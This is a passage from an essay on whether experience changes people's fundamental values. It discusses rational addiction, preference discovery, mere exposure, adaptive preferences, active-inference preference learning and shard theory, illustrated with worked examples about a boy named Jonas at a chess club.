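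Becker and Murphy cite the fall in smoking after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health as evidence that addicts look ahead. By one estimate, Americans were smoking 34 percent fewer cigarettes per person eleven years later. Smoking rates fell by more than a third among men aged 21 to 24, who are supposed to be impatient. The theory also predicts that smokers will cut down as soon as they hear that cigarettes will cost more next year, because a strong habit will then be more expensive to keep up. People who form habits without looking ahead would not react until the price rose.

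### Whether a stock can explain anything at all

One worry is that anyone can invent a stock to fit any behaviour. If Jonas had left the club loathing chess, we could say that he had built up a stock of boredom. Becker and Murphy need two stocks to explain why some people alternate between overeating and dieting. One is "eating capital", which makes people eat more and fades quickly, and the other is weight, which makes them eat less and fades slowly. They also let events such as divorce or military service in Vietnam add to the stock directly, since otherwise everyone who had never smoked would start with the same stock of zero. These additions are plausible, but Stigler and Becker rejected changing tastes because they let a theorist explain anything, and hidden stocks allow much of the same freedom.

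Defenders can reasonably reply that once a researcher has chosen the fading rate and the other numbers, the same numbers have to fit how people respond to past prices, expected prices, temporary price changes and permanent ones. Becker and Murphy predict, for example, that a permanent price rise will reduce the use of an addictive good more after some years than at first. Smith and Tasnádi (2005) add biological support in *A Theory of Natural Addiction*. They work out conditions under which forming a habit is best for an animal, and argue from research on opiates in mammalian brains that Becker and Murphy's assumption about past and present use is realistic. Some stocks are also easy to measure. Chess players have ratings, so if Jonas became keener without playing any better, we would know that skill was not the explanation.

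So the theory isn't empty. But it may not show that values stay fixed, because we can always rewrite a single utility function that includes a stock as a series of utility functions, one for each level of the stock. One would describe Jonas when his stock is 0 and another when it is 2, and the predictions would be the same. Becker and Murphy expect this objection and answer that "more than language is involved". They point out that in many theories of changing preferences, different personalities compete to control the person, so that a sober self joins Alcoholics Anonymous to restrain a drinking self, whereas the addict in their theory has a single consistent plan.

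That is a real difference, but it concerns planning. A person could foresee that her tastes will change and still follow a consistent plan that takes the change into account. She would cut down on cigarettes when she heard about a coming tax, as Becker and Murphy's smoker does. The evidence from smoking therefore bears on whether people look ahead, but hardly on whether their tastes are constant.

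The makeup of the stock matters more. If it is skill, Jonas's preference for chess is derived, because he always wanted absorbing evenings and chess now provides them. If it is only the fact of having played a lot, the preference is not derived. A single utility function can still cover his whole life, but in the ordinary sense he has come to want something he didn't want before.

### Finding out what one likes

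In the stock version, Jonas made no mistake at fourteen. Chess was worth little to him because he had no skill. Alternatively, he may have been wrong about how much he would like it.

Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Adaptive Utility*, point out that decision theory normally lets people revise their probabilities when they learn something, but not their utilities. They instead let people be uncertain about their own utility functions. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, explains that a person considers several candidate utility functions, gives each a probability of being the true one, and acts on the weighted average. Experience changes these probabilities, but not the true preferences, which the person does not choose. Houlding's example is someone choosing fruit for lunch who has eaten plenty of apples but never a banana.

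Suppose Jonas knows that an evening of drawing is worth 4 to him. He thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an evening of chess is worth 10 to him and a 70 percent chance that it is worth nothing, which averages 3. If he had only one free evening, he would draw. If he has ten, and one evening is enough to tell him what chess is worth to him, he should try chess first. He loses 1 point on average that evening, but has a 30 percent chance of gaining 6 points on each of the nine remaining evenings, for an average gain of 0.3 × 54 = 16.2. Afterwards his rating of chess goes from 3 to either 10 or 0, although what he likes hasn't changed. If he had the odds right, those two ratings, weighted by their probabilities, still average 3, which is why it matters whether a shift in the average was foreseeable.

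Averaging over candidate utility functions only makes sense if they are all on one scale, which is the difficulty Pettigrew had with Aneri's two careers. Houlding's solution uses hypothetical gambles in which both the reward and the person's true utility function depend on chance. He also doubts one of Cyert and DeGroot's applications, which treats fads as consumers learning what they like. He thinks it more likely that people's actual utilities change when a fashion passes.

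In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott proposed the "discovered preference hypothesis", the most influential form of the idea in economics. It holds that people come to understand what they want through reflection and practice, and that inconsistent choices in experiments are mostly beginners' errors. Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis*, 62 participants made repeated choices and saw the result of each one. Over time, they treated probabilities more closely to face value, as Plott would expect. But in a repeated-market experiment by Sugden and co-workers, practice removed the well-known gap between what people ask for a thing and what they would pay for it, while people still made choices that contradicted the prices they had named.

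Defenders of Plott can always respond to contrary evidence by saying that the participants needed more practice. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, observe that the hypothesis therefore seems to protect standard theory from such evidence, and discuss how to design experiments that would test it fairly.

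### An experiment with imaginary fruit

If people have to try things to learn what they like, they may never learn all of it, because trying something new means giving up something familiar. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, studied this with 646 people recruited online. Each player had a small budget to spend in each of 10 or 20 rounds. Bread was always on sale and always worth 65 points a unit. Ten fruits with made-up names appeared now and then, each with a fixed true value between 50 and 80 points that the player didn't know. The player saw only a "starting guess", which was the true value plus or minus a random error of up to 25 points for some players and up to 49 for others. Buying one unit of a fruit replaced the guess with the true value. Players earned an average of about 4.80 dollars for their points.

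By the end of 20 rounds, players had tried about 87 percent of the goods, and half of the players had tried everything, compared with 16 percent of players who had only 10 rounds. People tried fewer of the fruits that seldom appeared or had low starting guesses. About a third of the 20-round players had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but had missed at least one that really was better. Even so, in the last round these players earned about 95 percent of what they could have earned with full knowledge.

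The players also became too pessimistic. For example, two fruits might both be worth 70, but a player starts by guessing 90 for one and 50 for the other. She tries the first and learns its true value. She never buys the second, because bread is worth 65, so she goes on thinking that fruit is worth 50. Players therefore correct the guesses that are too high but keep many of those that are too low. Their guesses were right on average at the start, but by round 20 they undervalued the fruits they had never tried by about 15 points.

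The discovery account therefore predicts that the effect of an assigned experience depends on whether people had been avoiding it. Making the players buy a unit of every fruit they had been avoiding would have raised their valuations of those fruits by about 15 points on average, without changing the true values. Making them try randomly chosen fruits in the first round would have produced no average rise. So if Jonas had often been offered the chance to play chess and had always refused, discovery could explain why an unwanted year at the club tends to raise a boy's opinion of chess, unless boys like him already allow for their own pessimism. If he had never come across chess, discovery gives no reason to expect a rise rather than a fall.

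Delaney and colleagues assigned fixed values in the experiment, so it can't show whether people's real tastes are fixed. It shows how people would behave if they liked each thing by a fixed amount and could learn that amount by trying it once.

### Whether there is anything to discover

The main objection to the discovery account is that there may be no fact about how much a person values something before he experiences it. A person's senses of taste and smell plausibly determine most of how much he will like bananas before he first eats one. It is harder to say what could have made it true that chess was worth 6 to a fourteen-year-old who can't tell a bishop from a pawn. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise a related habit in economics of imagining a rational agent inside each person, whose true preferences would appear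 if we could remove the errors.

A disposition to like chess is not enough to make Jonas's liking for it a discovery. This is a problem for the reply that he was disposed to like chess all along, much as sugar is soluble before anyone puts it in water. The bereaved person in Strohmaier and Messerli's example was disposed to avoid parties if a loved one died, but nobody would say that the letter helped them discover that they had never liked parties. Jonas may also have been disposed to love the violin if the draw had sent him to the orchestra, and to hate chess if the club had had a harsher teacher. His liking counts as a discovery only if any reasonable route would have led him to roughly the same view of chess.

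Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, tested something close to this. He randomly divided 200 students into 32 markets and gave each student a sample of vinegar mixed with Lucozade, a sweet energy drink. The students stated the highest payment at which they would still refuse to drink 60 ml more. The middle answer in each market became the price, and everyone who had given a lower answer drank the mixture and received that price. They did this six times.

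The average answers in the different markets moved apart over the rounds. In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17 percent of the variation in students' answers, no more than chance would produce. By the sixth, they accounted for 57 percent. Students had moved toward the price in their own market, even though other people's tolerance for vinegar was no guide to their own. If students were discovering how much they disliked the drink, the averages should have stayed close together, because students were randomly assigned to markets.

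This is good evidence that practice alone does not lead people to a fixed personal value. It is weaker evidence about liking, because a student could find the drink as disgusting as before and have only picked up an idea of the going rate. A defender of discovery can also limit the claim to cases where the route matters less, such as simple tastes in food. I expect the account to work least well for causes and ways of life, which people care about most.

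### Reward as evidence

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that the reward people feel is evidence about their own values. They begin with everyday remarks. Someone may say that she thought she wanted a thing until she tried it, or that a goal she pursued for years was really a social script. These remarks express beliefs about values, and Wentworth and Lorell infer that people have something like a map of their own values, which they use this evidence to correct.

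In one example, a person eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. The diner then learns that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgust, which is a negative reward, and thinks less of them. After hearing that they are very healthy, the diner thinks better of them again, this time without any reward, because the diner already values health. Finally, the diner reflects that people have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths. The disgust would have occurred whatever the diner valued, so it is poor evidence about the diner's values, and the diner partly reverses the downgrade.

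Statisticians call this last step "explaining away". Suppose the diner thinks there is a 30 percent chance that escamoles are bad by the diner's own values, in which case disgust is certain. If escamoles are not bad, the diner will feel disgust only because of a built-in aversion, which the diner has a 20 percent chance of having. Feeling disgust then raises the probability that escamoles are bad to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 68 percent. If the diner becomes certain that the aversion exists, the probability returns to 30 percent.

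This proposal can be tested. If Jonas learns about his values from reward, he should discount rewards that had some other source. Suppose he realises that he enjoyed the chess club mainly because his best friend was there. His opinion of chess should then fall, even if he still feels drawn to the game. If it doesn't fall, the reward has probably affected him in some way besides giving him evidence.

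But the way people talk shows only that they have beliefs about their values. Those beliefs could be about something that doesn't exist, or something that changes while they study it. Someone who tries a thing and is disappointed may have learned about the thing rather than about their values. A man embarrassed by what he held sacred at seventeen may have had those values then and different ones now, even if the change feels to him like correcting a mistake. Wentworth and Lorell could accept all this and still hold that people reason *as if* they had fixed values to learn about. That weaker claim seems right to me, but it leaves open whether experience changes the values themselves.

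### Learning what is truly valuable

Some philosophers would say that what stays fixed is a fact outside the person. On an objectivist account, some things are worth valuing whether or not anyone wants them, and experience helps people see this. On this account, Jonas discovered a beauty in good chess combinations that was there before he was born, rather than a liking for chess that he had had all along.

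This view fits how people often describe acquired tastes. Someone who has learned to love string quartets will say that she used to hear a blur and can now hear four voices answering each other. She will seldom say that her preferences just happened to change. The view also explains why experience should matter so much, since a description of a quartet can't replace hearing one. Nor can a description replace practicing the skills that MacIntyre's chess-playing child may come to enjoy.

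A problem for the view that experience reveals value is that different experiences seem to leave people convinced of incompatible things. A recruit to a revolutionary movement and a recruit to the police force that hunts it may each feel, after a year, that they have finally understood what matters. They cannot both be right about everything. An objectivist can reply that loyalty and courage are worth something on either side, and that moral perception sometimes fails, as eyesight does. This is a fair reply, but an objectivist who says that experience reveals value when the result is good and misleads people when it is bad needs some independent way to tell the two cases apart.

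Researchers could test part of this view by randomly assigning people to activities that offer more or less to appreciate. If pupils assigned a game with arbitrary, shallow rules came to care about it as much as others did about chess, then seeing the game's worth could not be the main reason they cared.

Even if the objectivist is right, Jonas's utility function may still have changed. If he always wanted to spend his time on whatever is worthwhile, his new preference for chess is derived from that aim, and he has only changed his mind about what is worthwhile. But few fourteen-year-olds have such a general aim. If he only wanted some fun, and seeing the beauty of chess was enough to make him care about it, he has acquired a new fundamental preference, even though he had an excellent reason to acquire it.

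## The view that familiarity alone makes people value a thing more

The psychologist Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated exposure to a thing is enough to improve someone's attitude toward it. He used "mere exposure" to mean only that the person can perceive the thing. He argued that people can come to like a thing without getting anything from it, such as the absorption a practised chess player gets from the game or what a beginner learns about whether he likes it.

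Jonas is a poor test of this idea because he also played, won games and made friends. A better test is Emil, who waits for his lift home at the back of the room where the chess club meets. He sees the boards every week but never plays, and nobody talks to him about chess. If Zajonc is right, Emil will end the year liking chess more than if he had waited in the corridor, whatever he cared about beforehand.

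Zajonc begins with a news story about a student who attended a class in Oregon inside a big black bag. The other students were hostile at first, then curious, and finally friendly. But they may have become friendly partly because they enjoyed the joke, and not from familiarity alone. Zajonc sees a similar problem in earlier research on contact between racial groups. The people in those studies also cooperated and depended on one another, so nobody could tell how much contact alone had contributed.

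His claim is about what happens when a thing comes with neither reward nor punishment. He doesn't deny that people will like a thing more if something good comes with it, and avoid it if something painful does.

### Safety, uncertainty and ease

Zajonc's main explanation is that familiarity reduces fear. A new thing might be dangerous, so an animal does well to avoid it at first, but each harmless contact weakens the urge to avoid it. A young raven that sees a camera or an old bottle will fly to a high perch and stare at it for hours before coming closer. In another study he cites, infants cried when they first heard a strange sound, but by the fourth time they looked toward it with interest.

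Suppose Emil treats any unfamiliar activity as if he had already encountered it twice and been harmed once. He then puts the chance of harm at one half. If harm is worth −10 points to him, being near chess is worth −5. After eight harmless evenings, he has nine harmless cases and one harmful one, so the chance of harm falls to 1 in 10 and the value of being near chess rises to −1. More harmless evenings can only bring that value closer to zero. Fading fear therefore explains why people stop disliking something, but not yet why they would like it. Zajonc partly concedes this when he writes that a familiar thing may become "merely less repulsive".

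His later article *Mere Exposure* suggests a way to fill the gap. It treats the effect as a kind of classical conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to a signal as it responds to whatever the signal accompanies. In this case, nothing bad happens when the thing is present. If that absence is itself pleasant, people can come to associate the pleasure with the thing and like it, rather than feel neutral about it. The pleasure should also spread to other things, and the article reports that it does, even to things quite unlike the familiar one. Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc (2000) found that people's general mood improved after they were shown images too briefly to notice them.

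According to the safety account, familiarity makes people value a thing more only if nothing bad happens when they encounter it. If a club member teased Emil every week, the boards would still become easier to recognise and less puzzling, but they would not become a sign of safety.

Zajonc also links novelty to uncertainty about how to respond. A new thing resembles many older things, which may call for incompatible responses. To Emil, a chess match might look partly like a game and partly like an exam. This conflict is unpleasant, and it fades as one response wins out. Zajonc cites Harrison's finding that people came up with associations to Chinese characters faster after seeing them often. If familiarity works this way, repetition should increase liking more for a shape that reminds people of many incompatible things than for an equally harmless and legible shape that reminds them of fewer.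 The account also explains why people and animals turn toward new things even if they like familiar ones better, since they look because they are unsure. In Harrison's data, people explored most the kinds of things that others liked least.

A third explanation is that people mistake ease for liking. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) argue in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* that repetition, among other things, makes something easier to take in, and that this ease feels slightly pleasant. On their account, people judge how much they like something by consulting how they feel, so they take the pleasure to be a response to the thing itself unless they have reason to think it came from elsewhere. The effect is strongest when the ease is unexpected, just as people find their dentist strikingly familiar at an airport but not at the dental office.

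On this account, anything that makes a thing easier to take in should make people like it more, even the first time they encounter it. Reber and his co-workers tested this with slightly blurred pictures of everyday objects. Just before each picture, they flashed an outline too briefly for anyone to notice. When the outline matched the picture, people recognised the object faster and liked the picture more. The safety account can't easily explain this result, because people who have seen a picture only once have no record of harmless encounters with it.

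The ease account also predicts that liking will disappear when people attribute the pleasure to something else. Winkielman and Fazendeiro played background music while people rated pictures. A related word had made some of the pictures easier to take in. People told that the music might affect their feelings did not prefer the easier pictures, but people told that it might affect how easily things came to mind did. People seem to have based their ratings on the pleasant feeling rather than on the ease.

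Reber and colleagues think their account fits with Zajonc's, because ease of processing may be an early sign that something is familiar and so probably safe. Zajonc disagreed, and *Mere Exposure* states that this ease cannot explain the effect. *Cardiovascular change during encoding predicts the nonconscious mere exposure effect* (2014) reports that researchers still had not agreed on the mechanism.

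Whether Emil's values have changed depends on which explanation is right. If he has learned that chess evenings are harmless, his new attitude is a derived preference, since he always wanted to avoid harm. If he has mistaken ease for liking, he should give up some of his new opinion once he understands where it came from, like the diner who discounts her disgust at eating ants.

*Affective discrimination of stimuli* (1980) found that people came to prefer images they had been exposed to, even when they had seen them too poorly to recognise them later. Someone who doesn't know that they have seen a shape before can hardly believe that it did them no harm last time, so the new preference doesn't follow from an older preference for safety and a belief that the shape is safe. A defender of fixed values can still say that people always wanted to look at pleasant things, and that this shape has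 become pleasant. That reply works for shapes but is less convincing for a cause or a way of life, which people value for more than the pleasure of perceiving it. However, it is also less clear that mere exposure could make anyone value a cause or a way of life.

### Tastes that adapt to what a person has

The economist von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, builds a similar tendency into the theory of consumer choice. He calls everything a person consumes in a period a basket, and assumes that keeping any basket long enough forms the person's tastes. Preferences are *adaptive* if anyone who prefers a new basket to the old one, judging by the tastes the old one formed, still prefers it once the new basket has formed their tastes. Likewise, anyone who finds the new basket at least as good as the old one by the old tastes must still find it at least as good by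 the new tastes.

In his example, someone who lives in Berlin would rather live in Paris. If her preferences are adaptive, she will still prefer Paris after she has moved there and got used to it.

The condition rules out that Jonas, who was indifferent to chess, would prefer a life without it after a year at the club. It rules out nothing for Ines, who disliked chess and may or may not come to like it. The condition is therefore weaker than the pull rule, under which everyone who starts out hostile to chess moves toward it. People whose tastes never change also satisfy the condition, so von Weizsäcker's results don't depend on any change in taste.

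He asks how to judge whether people are better off when their tastes change with their circumstances. Suppose that Clara lives in Berlin and, with the tastes she has there, values life in Berlin at 5 and life in Paris at 6. She moves to Paris and her tastes change, so that she now values Paris at 8 and Berlin at 4, and she stays. But if she had come to value Berlin at 9, she would have moved back, regained her Berlin tastes and wanted to leave again. Each move would be an improvement by the tastes she had when she made it, yet she would keep returning to where she started, with less money each time because of moving costs.

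Von Weizsäcker calls a series of such moves an improvement sequence, and proves that with adaptive preferences it never returns to its start. His shortest proof assumes a common scale on which any basket is worth most to a person whose tastes have adapted to it. On this scale, Clara goes from 5 (Berlin with Berlin tastes) to 6 (Paris with Berlin tastes) and then to 8 (Paris with Paris tastes). Every move raises the number, and every adaptation raises it or leaves it unchanged, so the number can't return to 5.

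The general proof does without a common scale. With only two baskets the result follows directly from the definition, but with three it can fail. Imagine someone who ranks three baskets in these ways:

| Basket that formed the person's tastes | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

These preferences are adaptive, since each basket that looks better beforehand still looks better than the one the person left. Even so, the person goes from A to B to C and back to A. To exclude such cases, von Weizsäcker adds three conditions:

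- *Continuity.* A tiny change in the baskets or in the person's tastes never reverses a definite preference.
- *Non-satiation.* A basket with more of everything is always better.
- *Regularity.* Take any basket of two goods and, for each of two different tastes, draw the curve of all baskets that are exactly as good. The two curves either coincide or meet only at that basket. With more than two goods, he also requires that if someone can improve from one basket to another by way of a third, they can do so by way of some mixture of the first and last.

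This proof covers a simplified world in which tastes lag one period behind consumption. For continuous time, he must also assume that tastes adapt smoothly. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) combines the result with its converse, stating that improvement sequences never circle if and only if preferences are adaptive.

Von Weizsäcker concludes that we can call one life better than another if a series of improvements leads from the second to the first. Suppose Clara, with her Berlin tastes, had valued Paris at only 4 and so would have refused to move. She might still have agreed to spend half of each year there, if she valued that at 6. Once used to it, she might value the half-and-half life at 7 and a full move at 7.5. She would then end up in Paris with Paris tastes, at 8, and no series of improvements would lead back to Berlin. By this standard,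 Paris is better for her, even though she would have turned it down when she had Berlin tastes.

This standard is too generous. A cult can lead recruits away from their families through the same kind of small steps, each of which they welcome at the time. The theorem implies that recruits with adaptive preferences would not be led home by further steps they welcomed, but this is not evidence that the cult is good for them.

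Von Weizsäcker cites people's tendency to buy more of what they bought before as evidence that real preferences are adaptive. But Becker and Murphy's theory predicts the same habit with a utility function that never changes. Von Weizsäcker also describes how Prussia's kings struggled to make their subjects eat potatoes, and how the subjects then preferred potatoes to other staples. This comes close to a case where people are assigned an experience rather than choosing it, but the Prussians may only have discovered that potatoes taste good.

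Adaptive preferences may also have causes other than familiarity. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, suggests that people may resist change partly because they know their present situation better than the alternatives, which would make their resistance a matter of information. He also mentions "sour grapes", where people think less of things they can't have.

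### Preferences learned by counting

Familiarity plays a more direct part in active inference, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The theory uses probabilities to describe what an agent, such as an animal or a computer program, wants as well as what it expects. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) explain in *Active inference* that an agent has "prior preferences", which are probabilities for the things it might observe, and acts so that its observations will match them. The utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability under these preferences, plus any constant.

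In some of these models, the agent learns its preferences by counting what it observes. Suppose there are two possible observations, A and B, and the agent starts with one count for each. Each has a probability of 1/2, so the agent prefers neither. It then observes A eight times. The counts are now 9 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent prefers A, although A has never brought it any benefit.

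The gap in utility between A and B, which started at zero, is now the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. To double it, the agent needs 72 more observations of A, bringing the counts to 81 and 1. This fits Zajonc's observation that attitudes improve with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Under the pull rule, each experience moves a person the same fraction of the way, however many came before. Counting also makes old preferences hard to shift. If the agent had started with 100 counts for each, eight observations of A would have raised A's probability only from 50 to 52 percent.

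The arithmetic is the same as for Emil's fear of strange activities, where eight harmless evenings brought the chance of harm down to 1 in 10. But Emil's counts changed a belief, while his dislike of harm stayed fixed. In the active inference model, the counts change the preference itself, and no older preference explains why A should now be better than B. This is therefore a clear change in fundamental preferences, provided that these probabilities count as preferences. One could object that they don't, because a man with chronic back pain expects pain every morning without wanting it.

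*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) tested the counting rule in simulated worlds. The programs first learned how a world worked. The researchers then froze that knowledge, gave no rewards and let only the preference counts change. On a grid that stayed the same, the programs settled into a small area, and their preference for it became more and more certain. When the researchers rearranged the grid every 20 steps, the programs kept exploring. When they rearranged it at every step, the programs settled down again.

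In another test, programs moved around a small room with coloured floor tiles and grey walls. They came to prefer looking at the walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there.

These simulations show a shift toward content unrelated to benefit, but the researchers built that shift into the rule, so the simulations are not evidence about people. Sajid and colleagues compare the rule to how connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active together, which makes it plausible that brains could do something similar. They also note that such learning can produce preferences that conflict with a person's goals, as in kleptomania.

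Preferences also affect what an agent later experiences. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026), simulated agents with bodily needs such as hunger and thirst experienced a narrower range of bodily states when they concentrated on relieving one need. If an agent also learns its preferences by counting its experiences, an early run of A can lead it to seek out A, which raises the count further.

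### Familiar noises and chores

Familiarity alone does not seem to be enough to make people value a thing more, since people can live beside a railway for years, or wash dishes every day, without growing fond of either.

Zajonc can reply that neither case is mere exposure, because trains wake people up and dishes take effort, while his claim covers only contact without reward or punishment. He can add that the trains should be compared with an equally loud new noise, which would probably annoy people more. These are fair points, but a defender could afterwards find some drawback in almost anything people dislike, so a researcher testing the claim has to decide in advance which things are harmless. Zajonc also left open whether liking starts to fall after enough repetitions.

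Reber and colleagues point out that repetition makes a thing's meaning clearer as well as making the thing easier to take in. Someone who keeps looking at a blurred picture of a rotting carcass finds it easier to see, which is pleasant, but also sees more clearly what it shows. When the repetition is obvious, people attribute the ease to it and stop treating the ease as a sign of liking. The ease account therefore predicts that people will warm more readily to a faint tune they barely notice than to one they know they have heard a hundred times. It has more trouble explaining why some people seek out difficulty. In *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, Graf and Landwehr (2017) contrast the findings on ease with research that links preferences to things that are hard to process.

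Von Weizsäcker's theory allows for someone who washes dishes for years and still prefers not to, as long as they preferred not to at the start. People who were happy to take on a task and then grew sick of it are a problem for the theory. He answers a similar worry about food by measuring over longer periods. A person who has eaten meat all week may want fish today, but over a year people still prefer the mix they are used to. That answer works when the appetite comes back, but someone who gladly chose a trade and loathes it after ten years is a real counterexample.

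The objection applies most strongly to the counting model, because its programs did come to prefer a blank wall. Sajid and colleagues think that the rule needs a richer set of categories to produce distinct behaviour in a changing world. But a more detailed description of the railway would not explain why people dislike it. A better reply is that active inference doesn't have to learn every preference by counting. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) describes models in which certain observations are rewards and remain the most preferred, while the agent learns what leads to them. A mixed model could fix preferences about pain, hunger and sleep, and use counting only for things that affect none of these. The trains would then stay unwelcome because they interrupt sleep. Emil might still come to like the sight of a chessboard, but if the evenings bored him and boredom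 was among the fixed dislikes, he could like the sight less by the end of the year.

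## The view that reward felt during an experience reshapes values

On this view, people come to value things that were present when they felt good and turn against things that were present when they felt bad, so a boring year of chess would put Emil off the game. Reward here means the internal signal that makes the thoughts and actions before it more likely to recur. A trophy counts as a reward only if it triggers that signal, which a friend's laugh or a clever move can also do.

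Suppose Jonas notices that his knight can attack two pieces at once, plays the move and wins a rook. This feels rewarding, and his brain assigns credit, treating some of the thoughts and actions just before the reward as responsible for it. Those thoughts and actions grow stronger, so he becomes more likely to look for such moves and to play chess at all.

The simplest rule for this is

new value = old value + rate × (reward − old value)

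If chess starts with a value of 0 for Jonas and the rate is 0.2, three evenings with a reward of 1 each raise that value to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488. The increases shrink because the gap between the reward and the current value narrows. If an older boy humiliates him on the fourth evening and the reward is −1, the value falls to 0.488 + 0.2 × (−1.488), or about 0.19. This drop is larger than the combined gain from the previous two evenings. If the first three evenings had each brought a reward of −1 instead, the value would have fallen to −0.488.

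The content was chess every time. The reward sets the direction of the change, and the content only supplies its target. Under the pull rule, by contrast, the content sets the direction as well. (The surprise rule is closer to this one, but its baseline is the person's average evening and not the value of chess.)

Earlier values matter less and less under this rule. Each evening, 80 percent of the old value carries over, so after ten evenings about 11 percent of the starting value is left. Ines, who starts at −0.6, would be above zero by the third evening if each one brought her a reward of 1. This would fit the boldest claim, that experience shifts people toward its content whatever they valued before, only if Ines's rewards didn't depend on her values. If chess evenings feel as bad to her as she expects, with a reward of −0.6 each time, her value stays at −0.6 however many she attends.

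How plausible the boldest claim is depends largely on where rewards come from. In *The Evaluative Mind*, the philosopher Haas (2023) discusses what the neuroscientists Juechems and Summerfield call the paradox of reward. A video game awards points for shooting monsters, but nothing in the world awards points for the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, so the brain has to turn these sensations into rewards itself. It may have evolved mechanisms to do this. People may also acquire goals, such as getting married or going to graduate school, and feel reward according to how close they are to reaching them. Biscuits and a warm room would then reward Ines whatever she cares about, while winning would reward her only if she had already come to want to win. The boldest claim is therefore plausible for experiences that offer rewards such as biscuits and good company, but much less plausible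 for experiences that reward only people who already have the relevant goals.

### How value spreads to the steps before a reward

Most steps that lead to a reward aren't rewarding themselves. In Haas's example of making coffee, only the drinking is worthwhile, but grinding the beans acquires value as a step towards it. Temporal-difference learning explains how. It uses the same rule, but replaces the reward with the reward at that step plus the current estimated value of the next step. The learner can then improve its estimate for an early step without waiting for the end.

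Suppose that on club evenings Jonas hears the last bell, sits down at a board and wins, which brings a reward of 1. With a rate of 0.2, the values change like this:

| After evening | Value of hearing the bell | Value of sitting down at the board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.488 |

The bell gains no value on the first evening, because sitting at the board had no value yet when it rang. From the second evening on, value spreads backward from sitting at the board to the bell. Haas reports that the activity of dopamine neurons in mammals closely matches this method's error term, the difference between the new estimate and the old one. This match is the main reason to think that brains learn in a similar way.

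*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) proposes that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has felt reward, and that people come to value those situations for their own sake. The paper also describes how anxiety can spread to situations that might lead to a feared one. Someone afraid of snakes turns down trips to the zoo, then grows anxious about any occasion where somebody might suggest the zoo, and eventually about whatever might lead to such an occasion.

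Sotala also reports a result that the simple rule can't explain. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes, but when their bodies run short of salt, they start to want it before they have tasted it in that condition. Under the simple rule, their past unpleasant experiences of salt should have kept its value negative until they tasted it and found it pleasant. The rats' brains must therefore work out some values from the body's current needs, and don't just store a running average of past rewards.

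### Shard theory

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner built a theory of human values on reinforcement. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, summarizes it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values*. When a friend smiles, for example, the smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. The result is a "friendship-shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active when the friend is nearby and pushes the person to spend time with them again. Pope and Turner think that a person's values consist of many such shards, each strongest in situations like the ones that formed it.

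The main example is a baby who drinks from a pouch of apple juice. The sugar triggers reward, which makes her more likely to grab a pouch she can see. Later she remembers that there is juice behind her, happens to turn round, sees it and drinks. The reward then makes her more likely to turn round, but only when she thinks there is juice behind her. As she learns to plan, the juice-shard leads her to favour plans she expects to end in juice. It does not lead her to favour plans that would only set off the reward signal, because the reward strengthened the thoughts she was having when it came, and those were about juice, not signals in her brain.

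If this is right, Jonas should want to play most in the club room and less on a beach in August. A survey at the club would then overstate how much his values had changed overall. ErisApprentice (2024) doubts that values depend on context this much, arguing in *Shard Theory* that the theory resembles what psychologists know about conditioning but leaves out top-down influences on learning that may make values less tied to particular situations. For example, a boy who decides that he is a chess player may still think of himself as one at the beach.

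Turner uses shards to explain value drift, which he says happens when rewards greatly change which shards have the most influence in everyday situations. His simplest case is cocaine, whose enormous reward strongly reinforces the decision to take it. The resulting shard becomes active in far more situations than most shards do.

His more complicated case is Alice, an atheist who is dating Rick, a religious man. Time with Rick is rewarding, so Alice develops shards for making him happy and for making him like her. Converting would do both, but if she considered converting for Rick's sake, her other values would lead her to reject the idea. Her Rick-shards therefore steer her towards going to church for reasons that sound harmless: it's respectful, it's interesting, and she can leave if she notices herself being persuaded. She goes and eventually converts.

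Turner offers this as one possible explanation, but it is incomplete. If Alice can use her knowledge that church may convert her when planning how to please Rick, it is unclear why the same knowledge can't lead her, as an atheist, to resist. Turner admits that he is confused about how this works, and guesses that some planning happens outside awareness and isn't available to every shard. Still, the example shows how someone could come to value something they had been against. Alice didn't have to find religion rewarding at first, because she found Rick's company rewarding.

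Pope and Turner say that their theory rules some things out. For instance, it couldn't explain why people would become timid near tall sunflowers, because no past reward would have taught them to, and people don't in fact become timid near them. This does constrain the theory, but only loosely, because most lives contain so many small rewards that a theorist can nearly always find one to explain a liking afterwards. When asked about romantic jealousy, Turner said he didn't know how it forms.

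### Credit goes to what the person was thinking

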